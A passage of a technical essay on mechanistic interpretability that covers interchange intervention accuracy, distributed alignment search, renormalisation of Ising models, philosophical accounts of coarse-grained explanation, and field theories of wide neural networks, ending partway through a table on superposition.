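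The usual measure for networks is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats 100% as exact abstraction and lower scores as degrees of approximation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high score to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesised algorithm.

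A score means little without a baseline. In the pairs task with random inputs, the base and the source have the same value of B₂ half the time, and then the algorithm predicts no change. Swapping something that had no effect would therefore score 50%. A high score can also hide a pattern in the failures. If a description scores 95% but every failure involves the same kind of input, the description is poor for people who often use that kind of input.

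### Searching for a variable in a trained network

In the hand-built network, it is easy to see which units correspond to B₂. Training rarely produces a network this easy to read. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that researchers who trained a network on the pairs task found no groups of units that corresponded to B₁ and B₂. They found counterparts to B₁ and B₂ only after rotating the axes of the layer's activation space, so that each new axis was a direction involving many units.

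Suppose a layer of two units stores a variable u along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a variable v along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). In the base run, u is 1 and v is 0, so the activations are (0.6, 0.8). In the source run, u is 0 and v is 1, so the activations are (−0.8, 0.6). The researcher wants to copy v from the source run into the base run without changing u.

| What they swap | Activations | u | v |
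|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | −0.8, 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| Second unit | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| The part along v's direction | −0.2, 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last swap does what they want. It replaces the base activations h with h + (r·s − r·h)r, where r is a unit vector and s is the source's activation vector.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, which finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses a layer, a high-level variable and a number of dimensions, and keeps the network's weights fixed. The method starts with some rotation of the layer, swaps the chosen number of rotated coordinates between two runs, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation, by the same kind of gradual optimisation that trains networks, to bring the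 output closer to the algorithm's prediction. After many pairs of inputs, the researcher tests the resulting subspace on pairs that the search did not use. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares the swap to debugging, where a programmer pauses two runs of a program at the same line, copies one variable across and watches what happens.

Hard interventions can't describe this kind of swap, because they replace a unit's whole value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore extended the theory to interventions whose result depends on what the network would otherwise have calculated. One of their examples is changing one digit of a number and leaving the others alone. They require that, as with hard interventions, order doesn't matter when two interventions target different variables, and the later one overrides the earlier when both target the same variable.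 Researchers also have to limit how the layer can be redivided, since otherwise almost any algorithm would fit almost any network. Most work allows only linear redivisions, such as rotations.

In the original experiments, the method found perfect alignments for two relations: simple equality and lexical entailment, which holds between two words when one implies the other, as "poodle" implies "dog". Closer inspection showed that the representation of entailment broke down into separate representations of the identities of the words, while the representation of equality could not be broken down into representations of its two objects. So a subspace can pass the swap test perfectly for "entailment" even when that label is an incomplete description of its contents, because it consists of information about individual words.

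### Looking for the carry in a language model's arithmetic

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies the method to the carry in column arithmetic, such as the 1 that moves to the tens column in 47 + 35. It compares two versions of a language model, one after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and one after the full post-training procedure. It uses Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how many dimensions to swap, so researchers don't have to try each size.

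Each training pair consists of two four-digit problems that differ in the carry into the tens or hundreds column. Both problems have the same preceding output digit and the same carry out of the target column, so changing the incoming carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. The experimenters ran the search from three random starting points, picked the best result on a tuning set, and tested it on new problems.

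| | Supervised fine-tuning only | Full post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning problems | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| New problems | 1.6% | 12.5% |

A swap with no effect would score zero, because a success requires the answer to change. But a swap that replaced the target digit with one of the nine others at random would be right about 11% of the time, so even a score of 12.5% is very weak evidence that the method found the carry. Overfitting doesn't explain the failure, since the scores on the tuning problems were also low.

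The result undermines the claim that the selected subspace in layer 7 acts as the carry variable. The model might still have such a variable. It could be spread over several positions in the text or stored in a way that no rotation can isolate, or the search might have missed it. The strict experimental design made it possible to reject the claim about layer 7, whereas an easier test might have given a misleadingly high score.

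### Features that overlap

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) groups sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search as ways of finding linear features, whose values are readouts along directions in a layer. But the two methods differ in a way that matters for interventions, because distributed alignment search uses the axes of a rotated layer, which are at right angles, and a sparse autoencoder's directions usually aren't.

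In the earlier example with three features in two dimensions, the directions are 120 degrees apart. If all activations start at zero, moving the layer along the first direction until the first feature's readout is 1 lowers the second readout to −0.5. Moving it along the second direction until the second readout is 1 then takes a step of 1.5, which lowers the first readout to 0.25. In the opposite order, the first readout ends at 1 and the second at 0.25. The order matters even though the two interventions target different features, so they fail the first of the two requirements on interventions.

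The researcher can fix this by decoding the true strengths, changing one of them and recalculating the activations from the new list. As long as at least one feature is off, the more careful decoder described earlier recovers the strengths exactly and the order no longer matters.

### Matching every layer

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard. They call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful over a set of data to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives at each layer also closely match the network's own.

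The algorithm for comparing pairs does not meet this standard because it gives no values for the second hidden layer. To meet it, a researcher would have to add that the network measures the two differences, p and q, and compares their sizes. This makes the explanation longer but failures much easier to predict. A researcher who knew that the network compares sizes might well test it on very unequal differences, such as those in (200, 0, 1, 0), where the algorithm alone gives no reason to expect trouble.

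In another respect, their definition is weaker than the swap test, because it compares activations only on ordinary inputs. If two units in a layer always have the same value but the output depends only on the first, an explanation could give every activation in the network correctly while wrongly making the output depend on the second. Changing one unit at a time would reveal the mistake. Matching activations does not rule this case out, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi separately require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be causal, which presumably does.

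They also think that a network has one idealised explanation of its behaviour, which other explanations match more or less closely. Causal abstraction doesn't require this assumption. The short algorithm and the longer explanation with p and q can both be exact on the same sixteen inputs, at different levels of detail.

### States that no input produces

A swap can combine activations that never occur together. This isn't a problem in the pairs network, because the state after the swap, (1, 0, 0, 1), is also the state the network produces on the input (1, 0, 0, 1). But a language model's variables are often correlated, so a researcher who swaps only the part of a layer that indicates French might leave the layer with signs of both French grammar and English vocabulary. The network's behaviour in such a state may reveal little about how it normally works.

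A feature description can pass the swap test for the wrong reason. Suppose a layer has three units. Unit a is 1 for French text and 0 for English, but no later layer uses it. Unit b is 0 on every input. Unit c is 1 for French and −1 for English, and the network answers "French" if c + 4b is above zero. On ordinary inputs, c alone decides the answer.

We now swap along the direction that weights a and b equally. With an English base and a French source, a and b both become 0.5, so the total is −1 + 2 = 1 and the answer changes to "French". With a French base and an English source, a becomes 0.5 and b becomes −0.5, so the total is 1 − 2 = −1 and the answer changes to "English". Every swap gives the predicted answer, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. Yet the network does not normally use this direction to answer, because one of its units has no effect and the other never changes.

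Defenders of causal abstraction reply that constructive abstraction already excludes most artificial interventions, since it translates only values that some input produces. That rules out setting hidden units to arbitrary numbers, but not this swap. The readout along the direction is always one that ordinary inputs produce, and only its combination with the rest of the layer is new.

A better reply is that unusual states are sometimes necessary and often harmless. If two variables always change together, the only way to find out which one the network uses is to separate them. Swapping unit c alone also creates a combination that no input produces, with c at 1 and a at 0, but this is harmless because nothing depends on a. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes alignment search as dividing a layer into a subspace for each high-level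 variable and a remainder, the *behavioural null-space*, which has no effect on behaviour. Abnormal activity that stays in the null-space can't mislead anyone. Unit b seems to belong there because it is 0 on every input, but changing it has a large effect.

So the researcher has to check whether the swap has its effect because it changes something that is normally constant. In this example, they can repeat each swap and then set b back to 0. The effect of swapping along the direction shared by a and b disappears, while the effect of swapping c remains. This check is harder in a real layer with thousands of units, because many directions vary only slightly and few are exactly constant.

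Geiger, Harding and Icard put more weight on new inputs. They worry that a powerful search may find a subspace that plays the right part only on the inputs used to find it, and they think a good explanation should help to predict what the network does on other inputs. They cite work in which causal variables located using only linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on changed versions of a task. The task asked whether a price lies between two numbers, and one changed version gave the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

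## The view from physics that a coarse description needs a separation of scales

A swap test shows whether a description works for the interventions tried, but physicists can sometimes calculate how wrong a coarse description will be before they test it. They can do this when a system has a *separation of scales*, meaning that fine detail has only a small, bounded effect on the large-scale quantities of interest.

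*Renormalisation* is the main method for finding out what happens to the effects of fine detail. A physicist starts with a model of many interacting parts, where numbers called *couplings* set the strengths of the interactions, and chooses the smallest scale of detail to keep. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) divides each renormalisation step into two operations. The first, coarse-graining, sums or averages over everything finer than the chosen scale. The second, rescaling, rewrites the result in the model's original form so that the new couplings can be compared with the old ones. After several steps, the physicist can see which couplings grow and which shrink.

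### Summing out every second spin

The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising model, a chain of tiny magnets, or *spins*, each of which points up (+1) or down (−1). Two neighbours have energy −J if they agree and +J if they don't. As with the gas, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(−E/kT), so the probabilities depend only on K = J/kT. A large K means strong coupling or low temperature.

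Take three neighbouring spins s₁, s₂ and s₃. The middle one contributes a factor e^(K·s₂·(s₁ + s₃)). To remove it, we add up this factor for s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1:

- If s₁ and s₃ agree, the sum is e^(2K) + e^(−2K), which is 2 cosh 2K.
- If they disagree, the exponents are zero and the sum is 1 + 1 = 2.

We want to describe the result as a direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃, which would contribute A·e^(K′) when they agree and A·e^(−K′) when they disagree, where A is a constant. Setting A·e^(K′) = 2 cosh 2K and A·e^(−K′) = 2, then dividing one by the other, gives

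K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

If we do this to every second spin, half the spins remain, twice as far apart. We then rescale by measuring distance in units of the new spacing, which gives an ordinary Ising chain with a weaker coupling. Starting from a coupling of K = 1, three successive steps give 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11.

The shorter chain gives exactly the same predictions for the remaining spins. The correlation between two spins is the average of their product, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. In a long chain, spins r places apart have a correlation of (tanh K)^r, which is 0.113 for K = 1 and r = 8. After three steps, those two spins are neighbours with a coupling of 0.1137, so their correlation is tanh 0.1137, which is also 0.113. *Dynamical quantum phase transitions* (2015) writes the rule in the equivalent form tanh K′ = tanh² K. Each step squares the tanh and halves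 the distance, so the correlation stays the same.

### Couplings that grow and couplings that shrink

Now add a weak magnetic field that favours "up", with a strength h of 0.01 per spin. *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) gives the rule for the new field:

h′ = h + ½ ln[cosh(2K + h)/cosh(2K − h)].

The table also gives the correlation length, the distance over which the correlation falls by a factor of e, about 2.7.

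| Steps | Spacing, in original units | K | h | Correlation length, in current spacings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.020 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.037 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.059 | 0.46 |

The coupling K shrinks while the field grows to almost six times its original strength. A physicist who looked only at the original values might have neglected the field, because it was a hundred times smaller than K.

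Physicists call a coupling *relevant* if it grows under these steps, *irrelevant* if it shrinks and *marginal* if it stays about the same. The terms are most precise near a *fixed point*, a set of values that a step leaves unchanged. Without a field, the chain has two fixed points, K = 0 and K = ∞. Near K = 0, K′ is about K², so the coupling is irrelevant. Near K = ∞, the distance from the fixed point, measured by e^(−2K), doubles at each step, so the coupling is relevant there. The field also doubles at each step near K = ∞, but it is marginal at K = 0. In the table, it would eventually level off at about 0.074. Relevance therefore depends on the values of a system's couplings and on the scale at which someone observes it.

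The steps take any finite K towards 0, so a chain at any temperature above zero looks disordered at large enough scales. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024) uses this to show that the chain has no phase transition, meaning no temperature at which it suddenly becomes ordered.

### Why two dimensions are harder

*Interplay Between Approximation Theory and Renormalization Group* (2021) describes the chain as a rare case in which renormalisation creates no new kinds of coupling. This is because a removed spin has only two neighbours, which either agree or disagree, so two numbers, A and K′, are enough to record both cases.

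On a square grid, each spin has four neighbours. If we remove every second spin in a chessboard pattern, the sum for one removed spin is 2 cosh(K × the total of its four neighbours). This sum has three possible values, because the total can be ±4, ±2 or 0. To reproduce them, we need a constant, a coupling between every pair of the four neighbours, and a new coupling that involves all four. If K is 0.5, the new grid has a coupling of 0.33 between nearest neighbours, 0.17 between diagonal neighbours and −0.05 among groups of four. The next step creates more couplings, over longer distances. Greenspan and colleagues point out that the exact result soon becomes highly non-local, with interactions between distant spins, and that cutting off these interactions by hand restores a simple model but no longer preserves the predictions exactly.

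What we cut makes a large difference. The grid has a phase transition at K = 0.441, which shows up in renormalisation as a fixed point between zero and infinity. If we keep only the nearest-neighbour coupling, the rule is K′ = ¼ ln cosh 4K. This is always smaller than K, so the truncated model wrongly predicts no transition. A standard textbook repair adds the diagonal coupling to the nearest-neighbour one and finds a transition at 0.507. *Beta Function Constraints from Renormalization Groups Flows in Spin Systems* uses the Migdal–Kadanoff truncation, which it calls very crude. This method moves the links before summing, so that each removed spin has only two neighbours, and it puts the transition at 0.305.

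In Godfrey-Smith's terms, the shorter chain is an abstraction, because it omits half the spins but is exactly right about the others, while the truncated grid is an idealisation, because it sets nonzero couplings to zero. The diagonal coupling was half the size of the one we kept, and dropping it removed the phase transition from the model. Anyone who drops a coupling therefore needs some reason to think its effects stay small over many steps.

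### What an effective theory adds to a good fit

An *effective theory* is a theory that physicists use only down to a stated level of detail, called its *cutoff*. For example, we could describe the chain by keeping one spin in every r and treating the kept spins as independent. This is false for any K above zero, but we can calculate the error. The neglected correlation between adjacent kept spins is (tanh K)^r, so it depends on how r compares with the correlation length.

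| Distance between kept spins | Neglected correlation, K = 1 | Neglected correlation, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 0.85 |

For K = 1, the error soon becomes negligible as the two scales separate. For K = 3, the correlation length is about 202 spacings, so spins 32 apart are still strongly correlated. Keeping the neglected correlation below 0.01 requires a distance of 17 spacings for K = 1 and 929 for K = 3.

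Someone who had only measured chains with K near 1, and found that spins 32 apart looked independent, would have a description that fits those measurements equally well. But they could not know from the measurements that it fails for colder chains. The effective theory shows where it breaks down, much as the virial expansion shows where the ideal gas law does.

Renormalisation can also explain why systems with different details behave alike, which physicists call *universality*. In a chain whose couplings alternate between 0.5 and 1.5, removing a spin gives tanh K′ = tanh 0.5 × tanh 1.5, so K′ is about 0.45. A uniform chain with K = 0.77 gives the same K′. After one step the two chains are identical, although they started with no couplings in common.

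The best-known examples are phase transitions. Just below the critical temperature of a fluid such as carbon dioxide, the density difference between liquid and gas shrinks as a power of the distance to that temperature. The exponent is about 0.33 for many different fluids, and about the same for the magnetisation of certain magnets. Near the corresponding fixed point, these materials differ almost entirely in their irrelevant couplings. If each coarse-graining step halves such a difference, ten steps divide it by about a thousand. Only a few relevant quantities, such as the distance from the critical temperature, still distinguish the materials on large scales.

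### Does the explanation need an infinite system?

Philosophers disagree about why this counts as an explanation. Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics, has long argued that ordinary accounts of explanation, which look for the causes or parts responsible for a result, overlook what renormalisation contributes. In *Universality and RG Explanations*, Batterman (2017) treats universality as a kind of stability in which behaviour stays the same when the underlying details change, and he thinks this stability itself requires an explanation. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Collin Rice argue that a very simplified model explains a real system because we have a separate account of why the details that distinguish the two are irrelevant, rather than because of the features they share.

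The alternating chain gives some support to this. From a list of all its couplings, we could work out how that chain behaves, but not why a uniform chain with different couplings behaves the same way at larger distances. To explain that, we need the calculation that removes the spins. However, Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, argues against Batterman that such explanations do explain by identifying what the systems have in common. The two chains share such a feature, since the tanh values of two adjacent couplings multiply to 0.42 in both. For this example, at least, the two accounts seem to describe the same calculation in different ways.

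Batterman has also defended the stronger claim that some of these explanations depend essentially on infinite limits. A phase transition, strictly defined, is a sudden jump or kink in some property as the temperature changes. For a finite number of spins, every such property comes from a finite sum of smooth terms, so it has no jumps or kinks. Only an infinite system can have a phase transition in this strict sense, so in Batterman's view an explanation of phase transitions has to refer to an infinite system.

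Norton replies that the explanation uses only the properties that finite systems approach as they grow. The curve (x/L)^(2n) is smooth for every finite n. But when n is 50, its height is 0.00003 at x = 0.9L and about 13,800 at x = 1.1L, so it is practically a vertical wall. We can say this without imagining a curve with infinite n. Similarly, a real phase transition is so fast that nobody can distinguish it from a jump. Norton says that if experiments proved it was a true jump, they would refute the theory that matter consists of finitely many atoms.

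He adds that the renormalisation steps require finite systems. Physicists derive the new couplings by requiring that the sum of e^(−E/kT) over all states be the same before and after a step. For infinitely many spins that sum is zero or infinite, so the requirement cannot determine the new couplings. He compares the infinite system to a "sphere of zero curvature", which someone might add to complete a diagram of spheres of every size. This "sphere" would really be a flat plane, with no centre or inside.

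The Ising chain fits Norton's account well. If we join its ends to make a ring, we can calculate the logarithm of the sum over states, per spin, for any number of spins. For K = 1, the infinite-chain formula is wrong by 0.6% for a ring of 10 spins and by about one part in 10¹⁴ for a ring of 100. The formula is a good approximation for the larger ring whether or not an infinite chain exists.

The infinite chain is also well behaved here, so it is a legitimate idealisation, though it adds no information. Norton's argument about infinite sums does not quite hold here, because the correlations of an infinite chain are finite and obey the same rule for K′. His warning that a limiting system can have the wrong properties is stronger. An infinite row of masses joined by springs can spontaneously start moving from rest, which no finite row can do. Norton therefore thinks that introducing an infinite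 system risks error without adding information.

The chain cannot settle the dispute with Batterman because it has no phase transition above zero temperature, and the case for infinite systems is strongest where there is one. Even there, *Explaining universality* argues that the explanation need not involve infinite systems, although physicists refer to them while working it out. Franklin argues that renormalisation explains universality when physicists apply it to continuous fields, but that the "real-space" approach, which includes removing spins from a lattice, does not explain it adequately. If he is right, the chain illustrates the method well but is a poor guide to how much the method can explain.

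### When the details add nothing

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, offers a test that doesn't depend on infinite systems or on renormalisation. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, says that low-level details are *conditionally irrelevant* to some result if three things are true:

- Changing the high-level variables can change the result.
- Changing the low-level details can also change the result.
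- Once we fix the high-level variables, any further change to the details that is compatible with them makes no difference to the result.

For the alternating chain, let the high-level variable be K′ and let the result be the correlation between the spins that remain after one step. Changing a pair of couplings from 0.5 and 1.5 to 0.77 and 0.77 leaves both K′ and this correlation the same. Changing only the 0.5 to 0.77 would change both. The individual couplings are therefore conditionally irrelevant to the correlation, given K′.

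They still matter to some results. The correlation between adjacent spins in the original chain is 0.65 everywhere when the couplings are uniform, but it alternates between 0.46 and 0.91 when they are not. We can't tell these cases apart from K′. As with Strevens's rule, we have to name the result before we can ask which details matter to it.

Woodward's condition, conditional irrelevance, requires that *every* low-level change compatible with the high-level variables leave the result unchanged. This is stronger than the familiar idea that different low-level states can produce the same high-level state, which requires only that some different states do so. Conditional irrelevance is also what justified merging crimson and scarlet into "red" in a causal abstraction.

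He also claims less for coarse explanations than some philosophers do. If the condition holds, the coarse explanation is no worse than the detailed one, even for someone who could work out all the details, but it need not be better. If the condition didn't hold at least approximately, we would have what the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff call "model chaos", in which modelling a bulldozer would require modelling its quarks.

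Exact conditional irrelevance is uncommon, so Woodward allows weaker versions in which the details matter only for rare low-level states, or only outside a certain range of values. In a gas, for example, almost all arrangements of molecules with the same temperature, pressure and volume lead to the same large-scale behaviour.

Woodward's test gives the condition under which a coarse description is enough, but it doesn't explain why a given system meets that condition. For the Ising chain, renormalisation explains why and also gives the size of the error when the condition holds only approximately. Someone could apply Woodward's test to a new system by experiment, but they would not know how far to trust the result outside the cases they tried.

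### What a network would need

Greenspan and colleagues propose to build interpretability tools with guarantees of this kind. They do not claim that modern networks are renormalisable in physicists' strict sense, and they say networks are not guaranteed to have fixed points like those in physics. For the approach to work, a network would have to meet at least three conditions.

A coarse description needs a natural scale, which researchers would use to decide what to remove first. In the chain, this scale is distance. In a language model, it might be the length of text over which something stays constant, since a topic can last for pages and a point of grammar for a few words. The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may not correspond to any level of detail in the network, because the researcher sets it, even though a larger dictionary may split a "scientist" feature into separate features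 for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and colleagues want the cutoff in the researcher's tool to match the finest detail the network learned during training.

It also needs some form of locality, with each part interacting mainly with a few nearby parts. The units in an ordinary layer have no order. We can shuffle them, along with their weights, without changing what the network does, so "every second unit" means nothing. Researchers would have to find another measure of closeness, such as the distance between words in a text or the similarity between two inputs. If they chose badly, removing detail could make every part interact with every other, as it does on the square grid, and the coarse description could be harder to understand than the network.

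The third condition is a gap between what matters and what doesn't. Suppose a layer's activity varies along 100 directions, five with a variance of 10 and the others with a variance of 0.01. Keeping the five loses only 2% of the variance, and the cutoff is obvious. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 directions and the kth has a variance of 1/k. Keeping the first 100 loses 31% of the variance, keeping the first 500 loses 9%, and no cutoff is better than those near it.

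But variance is only a rough guide to what matters. The magnetic field in the chain started small and grew. In the earlier three-unit network, unit b never varied on ordinary inputs, yet changing it had a large effect on the answer. The gap between the directions we keep and those we neglect therefore has to be in their effects on some chosen behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues want guarantees that no disturbance confined to the neglected directions can change that behaviour by more than a stated amount.

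A guarantee for every possible disturbance is much harder to get than one for typical disturbances. Suppose a description neglects 1,000 directions, each of which can change an output by at most 0.001. Random changes mostly cancel, so their total is usually about 0.03, but if they all push the same way, the total can reach 1. Molecules in a gas almost never line up like this by chance, but someone attacking a network can search for an input that makes the changes line up. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic guarantee is reasonably achievable and regard the strict version as the ideal.

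## Field theories of neural networks and what they leave out

Physicists understand neural networks best before they are trained. At that stage a network's weights are random numbers, so theorists can ask which functions it is likely to compute. A network gives an output for every possible input, so its output is a field over the space of inputs. New random weights produce a different field, and a *statistical field theory* gives the probability of each one. *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories* (Howard, Klinger and colleagues, 2024) treats a single network as one sample from such a theory. The theory therefore describes a large population of networks with different starting weights, whereas a feature description is usually about one particular trained network.

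### From random weights to a Gaussian

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units and a single output:

f(x) = [a₁h₁(x) + a₂h₂(x) + … + aₙhₙ(x)]/√n

Here hᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i on input x, and aᵢ is the weight from that unit to the output. If we draw all the weights independently from the same distribution, the output is a sum of n independent terms. By the central limit theorem, its distribution approaches a Gaussian as n grows. Dividing by √n keeps the variance the same at every width.

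We can measure how far the output is from Gaussian by its *excess kurtosis*, which is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian. If each term has mean zero, variance v and average fourth power m, the fourth power of the sum averages nm + 3n(n − 1)v². Dividing this by (nv)² and subtracting 3 gives (m/v² − 3)/n, which is the excess kurtosis of a single term divided by n.

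For rectifier units with standard Gaussian weights and an input of length 1, h² averages 1/2, h⁴ averages 3/2, a² averages 1 and a⁴ averages 3. So v is 0.5, m is 4.5, and a single term has an excess kurtosis of 4.5/0.25 − 3 = 15. The excess kurtosis of the network's output is 15/n, which is 1.5 for 10 units, 0.15 for 100 and 0.0015 for 10,000.

The same argument applies to the outputs on several inputs together. A Gaussian with a mean of zero has no properties beyond its variances and covariances, so one function, the *kernel* K(x, x′), determines the whole theory. It gives the covariance between the outputs on x and x′. For our network and two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ,

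K = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/2π.

This makes the correlation between the two outputs 0.61 at 60 degrees and 0.32 at 90 degrees. If all we know about a very wide random network is that it outputs 1 on some input, our best guess for its output on an input 60 degrees away is 0.61.

### Where the Gaussian fails first

Physicists write the probability of a field as proportional to e^(−S), where S is the *action*. At infinite width, the action contains only products of two outputs. At finite width, it also contains products of more outputs. Greenspan and colleagues report that, when the weights are independent, the term with r outputs carries a factor of 1/n^(r/2 − 1), where n is the width. This factor is 1/n for four outputs and 1/n² for six. As in the virial expansion for the gas, but with width in place of volume, the first term we drop shows how wrong the idealisation is.

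In our network, the first correction multiplies the Gaussian probability of an output z standard deviations from the mean by 1 + (15/24n)(z⁴ − 6z² + 3).

| Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Correction, 100 units | Correction, 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.9% | +0.02% |
| 2 | −3.1% | −0.03% |
| 3 | +19% | +0.2% |
| 4 | +102% | +1% |

With 100 units, the Gaussian is accurate to a few percent for typical outputs, but outputs four standard deviations from the mean are about twice as common as it predicts. The factor of two is a rough estimate, because a 100% correction is too large for the later terms to be safely ignored. The Gaussian may therefore be adequate for studying a network's average behaviour at a width where it is inadequate for studying rare outputs.

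Depth makes the approximation worse. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* uses an expansion whose corrections depend on the ratio of depth to width. With 1,000 units per layer, this ratio is 0.01 for a network with 10 layers and 0.1 for one with 100.

### Two infinite networks

So far the weights have been random and independent. Training makes them depend on one another, so the central limit theorem no longer applies as simply. The effect of training depends on how theorists scale the output as they widen the network.

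Suppose training has to raise a network's output on some input by 1, the output weights have size 1, and each of the n hidden activations moves by the same amount d in the direction that raises the output. The standard scaling divides the sum of these changes by √n, so the output rises by nd/√n and d only has to be 1/√n. That is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.001 for a million. In the infinite-width limit, the output changes although no individual activation does.

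Theorists call this the *lazy* regime. It lets them treat the network as linear in its weights and calculate the whole course of training. The calculation uses another kernel, the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output on another. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* credits this approach with accurate predictions of how well linearised networks perform on new examples. It also cites evidence that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning, when developers adjust an already trained model. But the approach often overestimates how many examples ordinary networks need, because these networks, unlike lazy ones, adapt their internal activations to the task.

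If we divide the output by n instead of √n, the changes add up to nd/n, so d has to be 1 at any width. This is the *rich* regime. At infinite width the network starts with an output of zero on every input, but its hidden activations change during training. Theorists call this "feature learning", but the term need only mean that the activations on a given input move from their starting values. It doesn't imply that any direction stands for something recognisable.

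There are therefore two infinite networks, and we can't tell which one a real network resembles just from knowing that it is wide. As Norton warned, a limiting system can have the wrong properties. If we used the lazy limit to explain how a network learned to recognise dogs, we would be assuming from the start that its internal features didn't change.

An experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019), which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reproduces, shows the difference at a fixed width of 200 units. The network learns to imitate a smaller one with three rectifier units. The experimenters divide the network's output by its width, then multiply it by a constant. A constant of √200, about 14, would restore the standard scaling. When the constant is 0.1, the weights grow a lot and cluster around the smaller network's three directions. When it is 30, the error also falls during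 training, but the weights hardly move. Describing the trained network's hidden layer as three features would be accurate in the first case and wrong in the second.

In the rich limit, theorists track how units are distributed over possible weights, rather than tracking each unit. In the first case, this distribution would gather into three clumps, one for each direction, so a field and a short list of features describe the same structure. Greenspan and colleagues discuss a related result on grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples well after a network has learned its training examples. Before the improvement, Gaussians describe the inputs to the hidden units well. During it, theorists need a mixture of several Gaussians. After it, the network has entirely new features that match those of the network it is imitating. This result comes from small artificial tasks, where the researchers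 knew in advance which features to look for.

### Comparing the theories with trained networks

The *Maximal Update Parameterization*, or µP, extends the rich scaling to every layer and to the learning rate, the size of each training step. Under µP, the best learning rate should approach a fixed value as the network gets wider. Yang and colleagues (2022) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, at several widths. The best learning rate fell with width under the standard scaling but stayed nearly constant under µP, so engineers using µP could find it with a small model and reuse it for a large one.

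*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* counts this as a major success but concedes that the theory does not fully explain it. The proof is about infinite width, but the method is useful only because the best settings stabilise at much smaller widths. The result is also limited as evidence about mechanisms, because two networks could need the same learning rate and represent completely different things.

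Howard and colleagues test a description of the weights themselves. They argue that the field theories of most networks have no useful notion of nearby and distant points, so one cannot coarse-grain them by distance, as physicists do with the Ising chain. They instead use *Bayesian renormalisation*, which replaces distance with distinguishability. A weight is "sloppy" if changing it slightly has almost no effect on the network's predictions, so that the old and new values cannot be distinguished from the data. The weight's *Fisher information* measures this sensitivity. Training uses data to distinguish between more and more possible networks, and coarse-graining approximately reverses this by discarding the finest distinctions first.

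They trained many copies of a network, with about 2,000 units in its last hidden layer, to compute a quadratic function of two numbers. They then replaced every weight below a chosen cutoff with a new random value from the distribution used before training. As they raised the cutoff, the average error hardly changed until the cutoff passed a critical value, after which the error rose steeply. For a fixed input, the outputs of the trained copies also roughly followed the Gaussian distribution that the theory predicts.

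This shows that one trained network can have a clear boundary between weights that matter and weights that don't. But the target was very simple, and the width was chosen to keep the network close to the Gaussian limit. The mathematical part of the work also keeps the hidden layers at their random starting distribution and updates only the last layer, so it is poor evidence about networks that learn features.

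The boundary also depends on the inputs, so a sloppy weight is safe to ignore only on inputs similar to those used to measure its sloppiness. Suppose a model's output is θ₁x + θ₂x², with both parameters equal to 1 and inputs spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. The output's average squared sensitivity is about 0.0033 to θ₁ and 0.00002 to θ₂, so a cutoff between these values would discard θ₂. Setting θ₂ to zero changes the output by at most 0.01 on these inputs, but by 25 when x is 5.

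### A mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that results like these are early parts of a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training, internal representations, final weights and performance. Such a theory would predict coarse statistics, with more emphasis on average-case accuracy than on strict worst-case bounds. Its supporters accept that first-principles theories of systems as complicated as language models are a long way off, but expect theories of small parts, such as how to set the learning rate, to be useful much sooner.

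Much of this work depends on the *Discretization Hypothesis*, the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. On this hypothesis, adding units to a network brings it closer to the infinite one, much as dividing a metal bar into more segments brings a simulation of heat flow closer to the answer for a continuous bar. Nobody has proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely. It would be false if finite size gave networks some general benefit that they could not get any other way.

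Superposition shows that the choice of limit matters a great deal. Two random directions in an n-dimensional layer have an average squared dot product of 1/n. If the layer stores m features and a fraction p of them are active at strength 1, the interference in any one readout has a variance of about pm/n. The table assumes that 1% of features are active.

| Layer width | Interference, 1,000 features in total | Interference, 10 features per dimension |
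|---|---|---|
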